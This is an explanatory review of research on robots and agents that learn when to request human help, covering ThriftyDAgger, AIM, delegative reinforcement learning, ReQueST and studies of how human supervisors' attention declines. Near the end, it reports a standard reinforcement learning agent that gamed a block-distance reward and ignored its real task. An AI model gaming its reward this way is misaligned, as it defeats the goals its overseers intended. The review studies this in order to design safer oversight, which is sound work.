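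In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the methods started from 30 human demonstrations, and the interactive ones then trained for 10,000 steps. The table gives takeovers and human actions per successful training episode, and the success rate when the trained robot worked alone.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone |
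|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Agent | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer takeovers) | Agent | 1.5 | 13 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | Agent | 0.8 | 35 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | Agent | 1.0 | 8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often but kept them busy for longer. Under the burden formula, its burden was lower than SafeDAgger's only if a switch counts as more than about 8 steps, and lower than LazyDAgger's only if a switch counts as more than about 52. It also collected twice as many human actions per episode as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its higher success. The version without novelty collected nearly as many but did much worse, so the timing of requests probably mattered too.

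The agent also asked for help nearly twice as often as the 1% budget the user had set, since novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. More importantly, a budget limits requests regardless of how many states are dangerous. If 5% of an agent's states are dangerous and it may ask in only 1% of all states, it faces at least four-fifths of the dangerous ones without asking, however well it ranks them.

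### Learning when an expert would step in

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) uses an expert's corrections to learn when to ask for help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that fixed thresholds for disagreement among an agent's policies don't keep up as the agent learns. In one of their driving examples, the car in front turned suddenly and the expert stepped in, but the agent's policies still agreed with one another. In another, the policies disagreed on a curve that the agent could already handle.

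AIM trains a network, Q, to give an action a high score if the expert would probably intervene. In each state where the expert has given a correction, training reduces

[Q(s, a_h) + 1]² + f × [Q(s, a_n) − 1]²

Here a_h is the expert's action and a_n is the action the agent would now take in the same state. The switch f is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. The expert's action should score −1, and the agent's action should score +1 while f is 1. Once the agent has learned to act like the expert in that state, f becomes 0 and nothing pushes the score up any more.

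A second training term spreads high scores to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this term, success in the driving test fell from 82% to 57%. The expert has to lead the first one or two runs because the network needs some corrections to learn from. After that, the agent asks for help when the current state's score is in the top 5% of scores for states it has visited on its own. As in ThriftyDAgger, this threshold is relative, so it doesn't measure how dangerous a situation is in absolute terms.

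Cai and colleagues gave each method up to 2,000 steps of expert attention in a driving simulator and in a small maze with doors. The table shows the trained agent's success rate and, in brackets, the share of training steps under expert control.

| Method | Who decides | Driving | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% (45%) | 20% (12%) |
| Proxy value propagation | Expert | 62% (19%) | 34% (12%) |
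| EnsembleDAgger (disagreement only) | Agent | 60% (55%) | 38% (36%) |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 58% (21%) | 42% (27%) |
| AIM | Agent | 82% (24%) | 63% (9%) |
| The expert itself | – | 84% | 78% |

In the driving test, AIM and ThriftyDAgger used the expert for a similar share of the time, so AIM's advantage probably came from asking at better moments. In a separate test, demonstrations that AIM had requested trained a new agent about as well as those collected under constant supervision. The comparison with the expert-led methods depends on how the researchers counted the expert's attention. Those methods require the expert to watch every step, so their agents had 2,000 steps of practice, while AIM had 7,700.

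The expert in these tests was a neural network, which never tired or reacted late. During the first runs, it intervened whenever its action differed enough from the agent's, which is the same rule AIM uses for its labels. People also step in because a robot has stalled or they don't trust it. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no tests with people.

### Why some help is unavoidable

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of an irreversible mistake. An agent can take action *a* or action *b*. In one world, *a* earns 1 point per step and *b* leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, because each action leads to the trap in one of them. Ordinary exploration makes this worse, since an agent that keeps trying random actions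 eventually falls into a trap.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that somebody resets it. Other work gives the agent a safe policy or a list of forbidden actions in advance. Without any of these, the agent has to learn which actions are safe from someone who already knows.

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any action over to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true. It then learns as follows:

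1. At the start of each interval, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, it delegates the action to the advisor.
4. It updates its beliefs from what happens and drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

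The agent can outperform its advisor, who may choose almost at random among the safe actions. The bound concerns *regret*, the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best policy, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss. With a discount of γ, the agent plans over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and

regret ≤ constant × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

number of delegations ≈ constant × (1 − γ)^(−1/4)

The second line holds with high probability. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises tenfold. The share of steps it delegates therefore falls a thousandfold.

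The constants can be very large, because the regret constant grows faster than N^1.5. If we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound gives no useful guarantee until the agent plans over several million steps, even with ten hypotheses and two possible actions. The method also needs a finite list of states, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

### What does it mean for the share of questions to go to zero?

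*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many states. The agent can ask a mentor what the mentor would do, and it tries to make its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe nearly as high as the mentor's.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. An agent that asks for help a vanishing share of the time can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The agent never asks in most sections, so it has to guess there. Suppose each wrong guess carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. After 100,000 wrong guesses, the chance that the agent has avoided catastrophe is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

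The agent therefore needs answers that carry over from one situation to another. The assumption of *local generalisation* says that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar state:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two states, and L limits how quickly advice gets worse with distance. The agent must also know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. Under these assumptions, if n numbers describe each state, the agent's extra chance of catastrophe shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) as the number of steps, T, grows.

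*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The environment may contain traps, and nobody resets the agent. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action. Among the past states where the agent asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, it finds the nearest one where the mentor chose that same action. If that state is too far away, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action. It also asks on a few randomly chosen steps to keep improving the algorithm.

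Both the total regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. Regret here means the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor. The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps spent asking both go to zero as T grows.

The table shows how slowly this can happen when the constants are 1 and there are no logarithms.

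| Numbers describing a state | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps needed before the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A share close to zero can still mean many questions. In the first row, the upper bound is about 32,000 questions in a million steps and a million questions in 100 million steps, though a particular agent might need far fewer answers. The agent does not gradually stop asking during a single run of the basic algorithm, because the chance of a random question depends on the planned length of the run and stays the same until the end.

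Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which in effect means always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and no current method can do that. They suggest that recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, and the mentor's policy must stay the same throughout. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor.

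### Asking about imagined behaviour

A person can also judge behaviour before the agent has tried it. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, shows people imagined clips and trains a reward model on their answers:

1. The program learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, so that it can predict what would happen after a series of actions.
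2. It uses this model to create four kinds of clip: those on which several reward models disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like earlier clips.
3. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The program retrains the reward models and creates new clips, until the person is satisfied with their predictions.
5. The agent plans with the learned environment and reward models, and only now acts in the real environment.

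High-reward clips can expose a mistake in the reward model before an agent exploits it. If the model overrates driving across grass, for example, the program will probably produce a clip of a car on the grass, and the person can label it unsafe. Low-reward clips show the person dangers that rarely occur in the recordings. The program also favours realistic clips, because people cannot judge a scene they don't understand.

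In a simple navigation test with a simulated user, the reward model recognised every unsafe state and the agent never entered one. Agents trained with the baseline methods failed 75% of the time. However, the environment model was trained on recordings of random actions, which would be dangerous in a real environment.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the random actions with careful human exploration. The agent had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge of a platform. Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, which produced about 10 million video frames. Contractors then spent ten hours rating 700 imagined clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment.

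The trained agent collected two apples on average and rarely fell. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring. When the researchers repeated the training without the recordings that contained falls, the agent was about as safe as before.

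In a second test, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. The agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. ReQueST could still do the task because its reward came from people's ratings, though it sometimes touched the blocks when they were near its path.

These results depend heavily on the environment model. Apples faded in and out of the imagined clips, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. If the blocks were out of view at the start, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places, so the researchers chose starting positions where the agent could see them. They expected little improvement from recording more than about 100,000 runs and suspected that the model's design was the main limit.

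In principle, a good enough model would let people test the finished agent in simulation before using it. Rahtz and colleagues could not do this because their model didn't stay accurate over a whole episode. Instead, they chose the settings for their reward model based on how well agents performed in the actual environment, which would be risky with a real robot.

The method also needs warning signs that a person can see. A car approaches a cliff gradually, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go. The environment model's training data may not include a dropped cup. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording plastic cups being dropped instead and hoping that the model generalises.

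### How well do people answer?

Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once, in sessions of 350 time steps. With the agent-led methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help, whereas with HG-DAgger they watched the robots throughout instead of playing.

| Method | Takeovers | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
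| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People completed more robot tasks with ThriftyDAgger, even while playing a game, than when they watched all three robots. They reported more frustration and mental effort with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger. SafeDAgger interrupted them most and had the worst results. But LazyDAgger interrupted them only slightly more than ThriftyDAgger and led to far fewer completed tasks, so the number of interruptions wasn't the only thing that mattered. The sessions were too short to measure fatigue over a working day, and these figures don't show whether corrections got worse as interruptions became more frequent.

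Anthropic's study of command approvals gives more direct evidence. People caught about 17% of dangerous commands at first, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At those rates, an agent that asks less can sometimes be safer. Suppose a session contains ten dangerous actions, spread evenly. If the agent makes 200 requests that include all ten, the person stops about 0.8 of them on average. If it makes only 40 requests that include six of the ten, the person stops about one. Both results are poor, and a more careful person would change the comparison, but the example shows why a designer should treat people's attention as part of the safety system.

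Long sessions also affected the contractors in the 3D test. They fell off the edge despite clear instructions to stay away from it. Some spent whole recordings standing still or walking in a straight line, which Rahtz and colleagues attribute to the dullness of the task. Delays in the interface gave some contractors mild motion sickness. The researchers recommend frequent breaks and sharing the work among more people.

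Reaction time limits agent-led designs in particular, because a person who was doing something else has to understand the situation before acting. Even operators who are already supervising a robot can react late (*ValueFormer* allows for a 1.5-second delay), so a request made at the last moment would come too late. A forecast of the agent's path may help the person respond sooner, but the AIM tests don't show whether AIM asks early enough for people, because the simulated expert answered immediately.

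A robot arm can usually stop and wait for an answer. In the three-robot study, robots spent an average of 26 steps idle with ThriftyDAgger and 38 with SafeDAgger. A moving car can't simply wait, so it needs a safe action, such as slowing down, to take until someone responds. Agents also need a safe action when few people are available to help. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget for requests at night, but dangerous situations aren't necessarily rarer then.
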